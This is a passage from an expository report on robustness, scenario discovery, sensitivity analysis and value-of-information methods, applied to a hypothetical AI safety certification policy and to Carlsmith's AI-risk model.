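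Ben-Haim (2001), in *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty*, pairs this measure of immunity to failure with one of immunity to windfall gain, which is the smallest drift that could produce an unexpectedly good result. With only e and s drifting, an error of about 25% could double the rule's net benefit. Robustness also depends on the net benefit the government requires. If it requires 0.004 instead of zero, robustness falls from 26% to 13%. If it requires the full 0.0080 that the model predicts, robustness is zero, because any unfavourable error would bring the net benefit below that level.

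The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich has campaigned against info-gap analysis for years. His *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* describes its robustness model as "inherently local", meaning that it examines the area around a chosen estimate and stops at the first failure. Info-gap analysis therefore ranks a policy that works near the estimate and fails everywhere else above one that fails in a narrow band near the estimate and works everywhere else. This is a serious defect when people use the method because they don't trust their estimates. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), Sniedovich compares the method to the radius of stability, which mathematicians and engineers had already used for at least fifty years to study small disturbances around a nominal value.

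A defender can reply that the method sets no upper limit on h, so a policy must survive very large errors to count as sufficiently robust. A government may also have a best estimate but no defensible range, and then it can measure only distance from that estimate. This reply is more convincing when robustness is low than when it is high. A robustness of 12% shows that the certification conclusion is fragile, since nobody could claim to know all five parameters that precisely. A robustness of 80% would be reassuring only if the estimate were roughly right. Carlsmith's estimate roughly doubled in about a year, so an analyst of AI policy should at least repeat the calculation from several starting estimates.

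### Robust decision making

Robust decision making needs no starting estimate because it runs the model across the whole range of assumptions. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it from arguments there in the 1980s about combat simulations. When a British fleet sailed for the Falklands in 1982, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war before the fleet arrived. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations were for insight, not prediction, and the sceptics asked how such insight was useful.

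The RAND answer was that a model that can't predict the future may still show where a plan would fail. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, recommend the approach for "deeply uncertain" futures, where nobody can defend a single set of probabilities. It has five steps:

1. Agree on the options, the objectives, the uncertain assumptions and a model that connects them.
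2. Run the model for every option under many combinations of assumptions, which analysts call futures.
3. Find the conditions that separate the futures in which an option fails from those in which it succeeds.
4. Compare the options under those conditions.
5. Design better options, often ones that change course when a warning sign appears, and repeat the process.

In decision analysis, people usually agree on the assumptions and then calculate the best option. Robust decision making starts with the options, so people who disagree about the assumptions can take part in the same analysis.

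In 2000 David Robalino and Lempert used an early version of this method to study whether governments should add subsidies for clean technology to a carbon tax. They used a model with 30 uncertain parameters to generate 1,611 futures that reproduced economic history from 1950 to 2000 but differed by up to a factor of ten in emissions by the middle of the next century. The tax alone did best when climate damage was low and new technologies spread easily. In the other futures the tax and subsidies together did better, and where they did worse than the tax alone, the difference was small.

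Robalino and Lempert had closely examined only a few of the parameters to reach this conclusion, so they searched the others for counterexamples with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most promising candidates and recombines them. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. A single counterexample can refute a conclusion, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the conclusion holds, especially since the search can only try futures the model can produce.

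### Choosing and labelling the runs

For the second step, the analyst needs a sampling design, which is a plan for which combinations to run. A grid is the most thorough design, but five values for each of nine parameters already require almost two million runs. The usual alternative is a Latin hypercube. For 1,000 runs, the analyst divides each parameter's range into 1,000 equal slices and uses every slice exactly once, combining the slices of different parameters at random. This covers each range evenly, however many parameters there are, but it can still miss a failure that occurs only in a narrow set of combinations.

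She then labels each run as a failure or a success. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) describes a threshold on one output as the simplest way to do this. For a policy conclusion, a natural threshold is a net benefit of zero. Another option is a threshold on regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available option would have done. Futures in which the policy is only slightly worse than the best option then don't count as failures.

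The share of runs that fail is not the probability of failure, because it depends on the ranges the analyst chose and because values sampled evenly across a range are not necessarily equally likely.

### Peeling a box around the failures

A list of thousands of labelled runs is hard to use, so the analyst looks for a short rule that describes the failures. Benjamin Bryant and Lempert call this scenario discovery. The rule usually describes a box, which is a set of limits on a few parameters. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant 2009), a set of slides on the method, gives two measures of a box's quality. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box, and density is the share of runs inside the box that are failures. Enlarging a box to include more failures raises coverage but usually lowers density, because the box also takes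 in more runs that are not failures. The rule should also be simple, with few boxes and few limits.

The most common algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It starts with a box around all the runs and tests cutting a thin slice from either end of each parameter's range. It makes the cut that leaves the highest density, then repeats with the smaller box. It is called "patient" because each cut removes only a little. When the cutting is done, it can add slices back if that improves the box.

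The certification example is small enough to peel by hand. Five values of e (0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7) and five of s (0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25) give 25 runs. The rule fails in eight of them: four at e = 0.3, three at e = 0.4 and one at e = 0.5. Each cut removes all the remaining runs with one value of e or s, a much larger share than PRIM would normally remove.

| Cut | Runs left | Failures left | Coverage | Density |
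|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 8 | 100% | 32% |
| e = 0.7 | 20 | 8 | 100% | 40% |
| e = 0.6 | 15 | 8 | 100% | 53% |
| e = 0.5 | 10 | 7 | 88% | 70% |
| s = 0.05 | 8 | 7 | 88% | 88% |
| s = 0.10 | 6 | 6 | 75% | 100% |

The analyst has to choose where the algorithm stops. An analyst who chooses the box with eight runs can tell the government that the rule tends to fail when certificates remove at most 40% of the risk and at least 10% of development leaves. This description misses the failure at e = 0.5 and s = 0.25 and includes a success at e = 0.4 and s = 0.10. The last cut removes that success but also removes another failure. If missing a failure is worse than a false alarm, the government should prefer one of the larger boxes.

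Some error is unavoidable because a box with sides parallel to the parameter axes can't exactly match a sloping frontier. Analysts can rotate the axes before peeling, but the resulting rule limits a combination of parameters, which is harder to explain to a minister. Ter Horst and colleagues tested an alternative that divides the runs with slanted lines, but it did not outperform the established methods.

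Governments that agree about the results of all 25 runs can still disagree about whether to adopt the rule, because they may define a robust choice differently. The rule is better than doing nothing in 17 runs, so a government that wants to be right in the most futures should adopt it. A government that wants to minimise its largest regret should also adopt it, because its largest regret would be 0.011 if it adopted the rule and 0.022 if it rejected it. But a government that looks only at the worst outcome should reject the rule, because in the worst future it makes things worse than doing nothing.

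Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, warn that PRIM can get stuck, because a cut that looks best now may rule out a better box later. PRIM also has trouble with categorical assumptions, such as whether rivals copy a regulation, because cutting a category can remove a large part of the data at once.

*Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016) illustrates this problem with 110 runs, 30 of them of interest. The standard criterion removes a whole category, including five of the interesting runs. If the algorithm instead divides the gain in density by the number of runs removed, it takes a thin slice from a continuous parameter and keeps more of the data. The paper also adapts PRIM to handle more than two labels, which would help a government choosing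 among several policies. The usual approach of finding a separate box for each label can produce overlapping boxes, so that a future in the overlap has two conflicting descriptions.

### A renewable energy target

Bryant and Lempert demonstrated scenario discovery in 2010 on a proposal for the United States to get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They wanted to know when the policy would become unacceptably expensive. Their simulation had nine uncertain inputs, including biofuel crop yields, biofuel production costs and how oil supply responds to prices.

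*Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, from the open-source package EMA Workbench, reran the analysis on the original data. Of the 882 runs, 89 (about 10%) were too expensive. PRIM narrowed the data to a box in which every run was too expensive, but this box needed limits on six inputs and covered only 51% of these runs. Following Bryant and Lempert, the paper went back to an earlier box with four limits. It then dropped the limit on the cost of fuel from plant fibre, which could easily have been due to chance.

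In the final box, the supply of cheap biomass is below about 756 million tons (range 450 to 1,000), extra biomass costs more than $150 per ton (range $90 to $200), and demand for transport responds only weakly to price, with an elasticity between −0.2 and −0.42 (range −0.2 to −0.8). Of the 95 runs in the box, 68 were too expensive, a density of 72%. These 68 are 76% of all the runs that were too expensive, which is the box's coverage. Outside the box, fewer than 3% of runs (21) were too expensive, and PRIM found no acceptable second box for them.

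Each of the three limits allows at least a third of its input's range, so none is extreme. The policy performs poorly when all three conditions hold at once, which one-at-a-time testing could easily have missed. The figures differ slightly from those in the original paper because the two programs choose cuts differently, but the conclusions are the same. In the rerun, repeating the peeling on ten random resamples of the data gave the same three limits every time. This is evidence that the box isn't an accident of the sample, though it doesn't show that the simulation describes the energy market correctly.

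### Proposals for AI governance

Several people have proposed applying these methods to AI. One series of forum posts suggests an agent-based model, a simulation in which developers, governments and users each follow their own rules and react to each other. An optimiser would then search for policies that do well on several objectives across tens of thousands of futures. The posts sketch how this could work for fairness in AI systems and for existential risk, but call both sketches rough and preliminary and report no results.

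The MTAIR project had similar ambitions but planned to start from probability estimates. With robust decision making, analysts would instead start with a policy, look for the conditions under which it fails, and only then debate how likely those conditions are. That makes the method attractive for AI, where experts disagree widely.

A more practical proposal from 2026 calls for open-source software, or a consultancy, to help think tanks test their plans against shocks such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. A blockade's effect on AI development might depend on whether the island's chip factories survive and whether the United States has stockpiled chips. Scenario discovery would show which combinations of conditions would make a plan fail, and the think tank could then prepare a response and watch for early signs of them. The author admits that governments may keep those signs secret until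 it is too late to prepare. Think tanks that use the same model could also miss the same risks, and their plans could all fail at once.

The same author did not know of anyone doing this kind of modelling for AI governance. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run a full robust decision making analysis, or used scenario discovery, on a model of catastrophic AI risk. The software is free and many of the calculations can run on a laptop, so computing power is probably not the main obstacle. Bryant and Lempert could start from an existing simulation of the energy market, with plausible ranges for its inputs. An analyst of AI policy would first have to build a simulation that people on different sides accept as a fair test, and then get them to agree on ranges for quantities that nobody has measured, such as the share of developers that a safety rule would drive abroad.

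## Which uncertain assumptions matter to the decision and not only to the forecast?

A large model of AI risk may have dozens of uncertain parameters, and agreeing on a plausible range for each takes time, so analysts start by ranking the parameters and concentrate on those at the top. The usual rankings measure output sensitivity, so a parameter can come first without affecting which policy is best. The baseline risk P would be such a parameter if the certification rule were free.

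*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Switzerland's choice between three underground sites for nuclear waste. One criterion was the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. Some geological factors could change that probability a lot without changing which site was best, perhaps because they affect all three sites alike. Factors that affect the probability less might be more likely to change the choice, and those deserve more research.

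### Tornado charts

Suppose two inputs of the certification example are uncertain. One is Carlsmith's first premise, that powerful planning systems become feasible by 2070, which we will call the timelines premise. Its base value is 0.65, but here the value is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.8. The other is the displaced share s, which is 0.1 with probability 0.8 and 0.4 with probability 0.2. All other inputs stay at their base values.

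A tornado chart has one horizontal bar for each parameter. The bar shows how far the output moves when that parameter goes from the low end of its range to the high end while the others stay at their base values. The bars are sorted from longest at the top to shortest at the bottom, which gives the chart its funnel shape.

If the output is the risk without the rule, the bar for the timelines premise runs from 4.0% to 6.3%, and the bar for the displaced share has no length because there is no rule to drive developers away. If the output is the net benefit of the rule, the displaced share has the longer bar. It runs from 0.008 down to −0.015, while the timelines bar runs from 0.004 to 0.012. Only the bar for the displaced share crosses zero, so only the displaced share has a one-way breaking point within its range.

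A tornado chart of net benefit is therefore a quick way to display one-way breaking points, but like any other one-at-a-time test, it misses cases where several assumptions are badly wrong at once. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) describes this weakness geometrically. If the ranges of three parameters are the sides of a cube with the base values at its centre, the missed cases lie in the corners. Changing one parameter at a time never leads outside the largest sphere that fits in the cube, and that sphere fills about half of it. With ten parameters, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the equivalent cube.

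To find out how common one-at-a-time testing is, Saltelli and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2017 that dealt with sensitivity analysis, modelling and uncertainty. They took the twenty most cited in each of 19 subject areas, reviewed 324 papers and kept 280. Of these, 34% varied one factor at a time, 41% varied factors together, and 25% had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis at all. The overall share of inadequate papers is less clear, because it is given as 42% in the abstract and "up to 65%" in the conclusion. One-at-a-time testing is adequate for a fully linear model, but even if every model whose form was unclear was linear, more than 20% of the papers used the wrong method. The certification formula is multilinear, so the exception for fully linear models does not cover it.

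### Morris, Sobol and Borgonovo

In 1991 Max Morris proposed a screening method that still moves one parameter at a time but does so from many different starting points. Each move gives an elementary effect, which is the change in the output divided by the size of the step, Δ:

EEᵢ = [f(x₁, …, xᵢ + Δ, …, xₖ) − f(x₁, …, xₖ)]/Δ

For each parameter, the analyst calculates the average absolute value of these effects and their standard deviation. A large average means the parameter matters somewhere in the range. A large standard deviation means its effect depends on the starting point, either because the output curves as the parameter changes or because the parameter interacts with others.

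The effect of the timelines premise depends on the displaced share, s. When s is 0.1, raising the premise by 0.1 adds 0.0028 to the net benefit. When s is 0.4, the same change subtracts 0.0008, because a rule that drives away that much development does more harm when the baseline risk is higher. Morris screening averages the absolute values of these effects so that positive and negative ones do not cancel out. With ten starting points and 20 parameters, it takes only 210 runs, so people often use it to eliminate unimportant parameters from a large model before trying a method that needs more computation.

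Ilya Sobol's indices divide the variance of the output, Y, between the inputs. The first-order index of an input Xᵢ is

Sᵢ = V(E(Y | Xᵢ))/V(Y)

where E is an expected value, V is a variance and the vertical bar means "given". If the inputs are independent, this is the fraction of the variance that the analyst could expect to remove by learning Xᵢ. Saltelli and colleagues trace the formula back to Karl Pearson, who used it in 1905 to measure nonlinear dependence between two variables. The total index also counts the input's interactions with the others:

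Tᵢ = E(V(Y | every input except Xᵢ))/V(Y)

The total index of an input Xᵢ is the fraction of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew every input except Xᵢ. An input with a first-order index of zero may still matter through its interactions with other inputs, so only a total index close to zero justifies fixing it at its base value.

Variance can be a poor summary of a risk estimate that is usually low but occasionally very high. Emanuele Borgonovo's measure uses the whole distribution instead:

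δᵢ = ½ E[∫ |f(y) − f(y | Xᵢ)| dy]

Here f(y) is the probability density of the output, and f(y | Xᵢ) is its density once Xᵢ is known. The integral is the area between the two curves. Halving it and averaging over the possible values of Xᵢ gives a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means the input makes no difference. If the output has only a few possible values, a sum replaces the integral.

The table shows Sobol's and Borgonovo's measures for four outputs of the certification example. The last output equals 1 if the conclusion has reversed and 0 if it hasn't, like the labels analysts give runs in scenario discovery.

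| Output | Timelines: S | Timelines: T | Timelines: δ | Displaced share: S | Displaced share: T | Displaced share: δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without the rule | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk with the rule | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Net benefit | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Conclusion has reversed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

The displaced share accounts for most of the variance in net benefit, and timelines have no effect on the reversal indicator. An analyst who looked only at the risk without the rule would instead conclude that only timelines matter.

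Borgonovo's measure still ranks timelines first on net benefit. It counts any change in the distribution, even when the new values are close to the old ones, and learning the value of the timelines premise always rules out half of the possible results. The example exaggerates this effect because each input has only two values. Even so, switching from risk to net benefit does not guarantee that the most important assumption ranks first.

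### What it is worth to learn an assumption

The reversal indicator does not measure how much the government would lose from a wrong decision. Suppose the cost of the rule, c, is also uncertain and equally likely to be 0.0065 or 0.0135. Learning c before deciding would change the government's decision half the time, while learning the displaced share would change it a fifth of the time. But when c is 0.0135, the expected net benefit is about 0.0001 below zero, so the government would lose almost nothing by adopting the rule anyway. It would lose much more when the displaced share is 0.4, where the net benefit is −0.015.

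Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, criticised existing measures for considering only how likely a decision is to change and not what the change is worth. They proposed using the value of information instead. If u(a, X) is the value of option a when the uncertain inputs are X, the expected value of perfect information is

EVPI = E[maxₐ u(a, X)] − maxₐ E[u(a, X)]

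The first term is the expected result if the decision-maker learns every input and then chooses the best option. The second is the expected result if she has to choose first. For a single input, the expected value of partial perfect information is

EVPPI(Xᵢ) = E[maxₐ E(u(a, X) | Xᵢ)] − maxₐ E[u(a, X)]

In the certification example, doing nothing has a value of zero and the rule has a value of N. With the timelines premise at its average of 0.65, N is 0.0080 if the displaced share s is 0.1 and −0.0151 if s is 0.4. These cases have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so a government that doesn't know s can expect 0.8 × 0.0080 − 0.2 × 0.0151, or about 0.0034, from the rule and adopts it. If the government learns s first, it adopts the rule only when s is 0.1 and can expect 0.8 × 0.0080, or about 0.0064. Learning s is therefore worth about 0.0030, which is the 20% chance that the decision changes multiplied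 by the loss of 0.0151 that the change avoids.

The government would accept up to 0.3 percentage points of extra risk, or an equivalent cost, to learn s. A real study would be worth less because it could be wrong. For example, a survey of developers that identifies the correct value of s 80% of the time, whichever value that is, would be worth about 0.11 percentage points. If the survey were right less than about 68% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because the government would adopt the rule whatever the result.

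If the government learned that the right figure for the timelines premise is 0.5, the estimated risk would fall to 4.0% and the expected net benefit to 0.0003. If it learned that the figure is 0.8, they would rise to 6.3% and 0.0064. The government would adopt the rule in both cases, so the information has no value for its decision, even though the timelines premise explains all the variation in the risk without the rule.

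Learning the right figure is worth zero only because the range stops just above 0.49, where the decision reverses. If the two candidate figures were 0.4 and 0.9, learning which was right would be worth about 0.0009. Knowing whether developers will be able to build such systems by 2070 would also be valuable, because if they can't, the rule imposes a loss of 0.01 and prevents nothing. But nobody can find that out before deciding. Straub and colleagues recommend separating uncertainty that research can reduce from uncertainty that it can't, and calculating the value of information only for the reducible part.

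The values of separate pieces of information do not simply add up. In the earlier case, a fall in e to 0.4 and a rise in s to 0.18 reverse the conclusion only in combination. If each change has an independent probability of one quarter, learning e or s alone is worth nothing, because the rule still looks worthwhile on average after bad news about either one. Learning both is worth about 0.00015. Two pieces of information can also be worth less together than the sum of their separate values, when either would be enough to prevent the same mistake. An analyst should therefore check a parameter's value in combination with others before giving it a low priority.

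### A medical example

In *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (1999), Felli and Hazen compared their measure with conventional threshold analysis on a published study of treatments for a throat cancer. The best treatment was surgery followed by radiation, with an expected 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival. The study had graphed one or two parameters at a time and concluded that this choice was sensitive to five of them, including the risk of dying in surgery and the extra benefit of combining the two treatments.

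Felli and Hazen assigned a probability distribution to most of the parameters and used simulation to estimate the value of learning each one. Learning any one of the five supposedly sensitive parameters was worth less than 1.2% of the 108 weeks, or about nine days. The most valuable parameter to learn was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone, which the original authors had not identified as sensitive. Learning all the parameters together was worth about six weeks.

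The missed parameter isn't in any of the graphs that Felli and Hazen list, so the original authors may have missed it only because they never varied it. The five false alarms are therefore better evidence against threshold analysis. A breaking point can lie within a plausible range and still matter little if values beyond it are unlikely or the options are almost equally good there. But Felli and Hazen had to choose the distributions themselves, and they acknowledge that only the decision-maker can say how many weeks count as significant.

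### The nested calculation

The formula for a single parameter contains an average inside another average, which Brennan, Kharroubi and colleagues (2007), in *Calculating Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information in Cost-Effectiveness Models*, call two nested expectations. O'Hagan, one of the paper's authors, had also worked on the problem with Jeremy Oakley. In a simulation, the calculation has five steps:

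1. Draw a value for the parameter of interest.
2. Keep it fixed, draw many sets of values for the other parameters, and average the result of each option.
3. Record the average for the best option.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times and average the recorded values.
5. Subtract the average result of the option that is best without the information.

With 1,000 draws in each loop, this takes a million runs for every option. Using fewer draws in the inner loop tends to make information look too valuable, because the analyst picks the option with the higher average, which is sometimes ahead only by chance. For example, when the timelines premise is 0.5, the true expected net benefit is 0.0003, but the average of 100 draws of the displaced share would be negative about a third of the time. The simulation would then count a benefit from avoiding a mistake that the government would not have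 made.

Other methods need much less computation. For one parameter, the analyst can run the model once with many random sets of inputs, sort the runs by that parameter and divide them into groups. She then finds the best option within each group and averages the results. Strong and Oakley (2013) address the one-parameter case in *An Efficient Method for Computing Single-Parameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information*.

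### The conditional trees study

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (2024) is the closest thing to a value-of-information study of AI risk. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, by 2100. The interviewers then asked for events, each at least 10% likely, that would change this estimate a lot.

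The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions that will resolve clearly as yes or no. Eight sceptical superforecasters, who had also taken part in the institute's adversarial collaboration, spent about a minute judging each question. They then scored 13 of the questions more carefully. Eleven concerned experts scored random selections from a similar set, so each question had only four to six expert scores.

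The score is based on Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If an answer moves a forecaster's estimate from q to p, the divergence is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The researchers calculated this for "yes" and for "no" and weighted the results by how likely the forecaster thought each answer was. They then divided the total by the most she could gain, which is the value of learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction. A score of 100% means that the answer to the question would remove all her uncertainty about extinction.

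One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of things like voting, their money or the internet. The extinction estimate would rise to 10% if this happened and fall to about 0.05% if it didn't. The question's score for this person is 25%.

| Event (deadline) | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
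| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective (2050) | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of voting, money, travel, housing or the internet (2030) | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (2030) | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system for seeking power (2050) | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention to safety (2070) | 0.5% | 10.2% |
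| No system is both generally capable and aligned (2070) | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters tended to favour questions about visible harm, while the experts gave their highest scores to questions about alignment. Both groups ranked the loss of access to voting and other services first among the 2030 questions, but for the superforecasters this was largely because one person gave it a score of 25%. None of the differences between questions' average scores was statistically significant. There is better evidence that the interviews were worthwhile. Among questions about 2030, the superforecasters found those from the interviews nine times as informative, on average, as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) later opened four of the most informative questions to public forecasts.

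McCaslin and colleagues call their score "value of information", but it measures changes in belief. It includes no options or payoffs, so it can't show whether an answer would change anyone's choice. In the certification example, applying the score to the risk without the rule gives the displaced share zero and the timelines premise 0.7% of the maximum, which would put the premise about halfway down the superforecasters' list. For the government's decision, however, the displaced share is worth 0.0030 and the timelines premise is worth nothing.

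Whether an answer affects a choice also depends on how far the forecaster is from a breaking point. Even the most reassuring answer to the experts' top question for each deadline would lower their average risk estimate only from about 17% to about 10%. That is still far above the 2.9% at which the certification rule becomes worthwhile with a displaced share of 0.1, so these experts should support the rule whatever the answers are. The superforecaster who would move from 0.1% to 10% should oppose the rule now and support it if the event happens. But this person gives the event only a 0.5% chance, so the information is worth about 0.0001, despite its very high score.

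An answer also has to arrive in time to affect the decision. The experts found questions about 2050 to 2070 much more informative than those about 2030, with average scores of 5.9% and 0.6%, but a government deciding on a certification rule this decade can't wait for those answers. McCaslin and colleagues describe question-writing as the first stage of a longer process. In a later stage, experts and forecasters would estimate how much different policies would reduce the risk and what they would cost. Those estimates are needed to calculate what an answer is worth to a government.

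## What if the causal diagram itself is wrong?

An analyst who varies only the numbers in a causal model takes its causal links for granted. Suppose the analyst in the certification example had never thought of developers leaving the country. Her model would have only three parameters, the baseline risk P, the effectiveness e and the cost c, and the net benefit would be

N = Pe − c

With the base values this is 0.0157, about twice the 0.0080 of the full model. No values she tries can make the rule raise the risk of catastrophe, because neither P nor e can be negative. The worst result she could find is a loss of c, when the government pays for certificates that do nothing. But in the full model, the rule raises the risk by half a percentage point if 40% of development leaves.

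She could reproduce that result by setting e to −0.1. But nobody includes negative values in the range for a safety certificate's effectiveness unless they already suspect that certificates can backfire.

Structural uncertainty is easier to handle when the analyst suspects a particular link. She can add the link to the model and vary its strength, with zero meaning that the link is absent. The displaced share, s, works this way. At s = 0 the full model becomes the three-parameter one, and the breaking point of 0.20 is the strength at which the doubtful link changes the decision.

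### Premises that depend on each other

Links can also be missing between a model's inputs. Carlsmith made each probability conditional on the earlier premises, so multiplying them is valid however closely the premises are related. But the product is wrong if someone estimates premise five without really imagining a world where premise four is true. Carlsmith listed this as a possible bias of his method, since people may find it hard to update on the earlier premises and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

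The pace of AI progress plausibly affects both premise four (over a trillion dollars of damage) and premise five (the disempowerment of nearly all of humanity). Carlsmith's doubts about premise four rest partly on the warnings that smaller failures would give, and he finds premise five less certain if progress is slow. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, with these invented probabilities:

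| Pace of progress | Premise 4 | Premise 5, given premise 4 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Slow | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

The averages for the two premises are Carlsmith's own figures, and multiplying them gives 0.26. But the probability that both come true is 0.31, so the risk of catastrophe is about 6.1%, not 5.1%. Multiplying the averages ignores that a trillion dollars of damage would be evidence of fast progress. Once premise four has come true, the chance that progress is fast rises from 50% to 69%, which raises the probability of premise five from 0.40 to 0.48. An analyst who used 0.48 from the start would get 6.1% without modeling the pace of progress.

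The higher risk moves the breaking point for the displaced share from 0.20 to about 0.22, which would change the decision only for a government that expects between 20% and about 22% of development to leave. Dependence can also lower the risk. If heavy early damage makes governments act, premise five might be least likely in the worlds where premise four is most likely. Swapping the two values for premise five gives a risk of 4.1% and a breaking point of 0.17. As long as the averages stay at 0.65 and 0.40, the risk stays between 1.0% and 7.9% under any pattern of dependence. The rule stops being worthwhile if the risk falls to 2.9%, so only strong dependence that lowers the risk would reverse the conclusion.

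A common cause can distort the result more if it also affects how well the policy works. Certificates may work badly when progress is fast, because inspectors can't keep up. Let e be 0.2 if progress is fast and 0.8 if it is slow. Its average is still 0.5, and every other input also keeps its base value on average. But most of the risk is now in the fast world, where the rule does little, so the net benefit falls to −0.0008 and the government should reject the rule.

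### Adding time to Carlsmith's model

In an essay entered in an Open Philanthropy contest on AI risk, a writer who has taught modelling in health economics argues more generally that people who model AI risk put great effort into refining their parameters and very little into questioning their models' structure. To show how this can mislead, the writer changes one structural assumption in Carlsmith's model.

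Carlsmith's model treats six steps as weighted coin flips. If all six go badly, there is a catastrophe, and the order of events in the wider world doesn't matter. The essay gives each step a duration and adds two competing outcomes. One is a complete solution to alignment, which ends the danger from out-of-control AI. The other is a different kind of disaster, such as a pandemic or a permanent totalitarian government. Whichever of the three outcomes happens first rules out the other two.

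The author simulated the race thousands of times, drawing the dates from his own 2022 survey of people who follow AI risk and holding the probabilities at their averages. The estimated risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

The risk estimate falls because it uses the whole spread of dates. In the survey, the median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and the median date for solving alignment was 2060. If everything happened at its median date, alignment would be solved a few years too late. But about a fifth of the responses put alignment first. Suppose, for example, that catastrophe is due in 2040, 2055 or 2070 and alignment in 2045, 2060 or 2075, with all nine combinations equally likely. Alignment comes first in three of them, which would cut a risk of 9.8% by a third, to 6.5%.

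Part of the probability behind the essay's own 3.1-point fall moved to the other disasters, so the fall is not all good news. The author also admits that the survey had design errors and that alignment may not come as a single step that removes all the danger. He claims only that his model suits questions in which dates matter, not that it is better than Carlsmith's in general.

The essay doesn't compare policies, but its estimates can be used in the certification formula. Both 9.8% and 6.7% are well above the 2.9% at which the rule becomes worthwhile, so the government should adopt it either way. The breaking point for the displaced share falls from 0.27 to 0.23, which would change the decision only for a government that expects a share between those two values.

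The new structure matters much more for a policy of delay. The essay assumes that somebody builds the AI before 2070, and given that assumption, the coin-flip model contains no dates. An analyst could get 6.7% from that model by lowering any one of the premises, but no choice of probabilities would give a pause a benefit to weigh against its downside. In the race, delay gives alignment researchers more time. Moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk, and each year of delay adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome. A pause would then be worthwhile if the downside of a year's delay were less than 0.001 on the scale used for c. The author has little confidence in that figure, and the link between delay and risk matters more than the number.

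### How strong would an unmodelled cause have to be?

If an input to a policy model comes from a study of real companies or countries, statisticians and economists can calculate how strong a missing cause would have to be to overturn the finding. Suppose a study of a voluntary certification scheme finds that certified developers have half as many serious incidents as the others, and the analyst takes e = 0.5 from this study. Cautious developers may be more likely to apply for a certificate and less likely to have incidents. If the study didn't measure caution, caution is an unmeasured confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome that can make a certificate look more effective than it is.

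Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived a limit on how much distortion a confounder can cause. Let a be the largest ratio by which the confounder differs in frequency between treated and untreated groups, and b the largest ratio by which it changes the risk of the outcome. The confounder can then change the observed risk ratio by a factor of at most

ab/(a + b − 1)

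To explain away a risk ratio of RR completely, this factor has to be at least RR. If a and b are equal, each must be at least

RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

This is the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding (2017) named in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*. If incidents halve, the risk ratio is 0.5, which the analyst inverts to 2. The E-value for a ratio of 2 is 3.41, so caution would need an association of 3.41 with both certification and incidents to account for the whole difference. If one association is weaker, the other has to be stronger. For example, if a is 2.5, b has to be 6.

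The limit holds for any number of confounders of any type. Someone still has to judge whether a developer's caution could plausibly have effects that large, and Ding and VanderWeele point out that any such judgement is an assumption.

The threshold of 3.41 is also wrong for a policy decision. A confounder of that strength could account for the certificates' whole apparent effect, but a weaker one can overturn the policy, because the rule stops being worthwhile once e falls to 0.33. That happens if the true risk ratio is 0.67 instead of 0.50, and by Ding and VanderWeele's formula for partial explanations, a confounder with a strength of just over 2 could explain that difference. A study with a reassuring E-value can therefore still leave the policy close to its breaking point.

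The robustness value, from Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, does a similar job for regressions. It measures confounders by the share of variation they explain in the treatment and in the outcome, after the study has accounted for everything it measured. The formula is

RV = ½[√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²], where f = q|t|/√df

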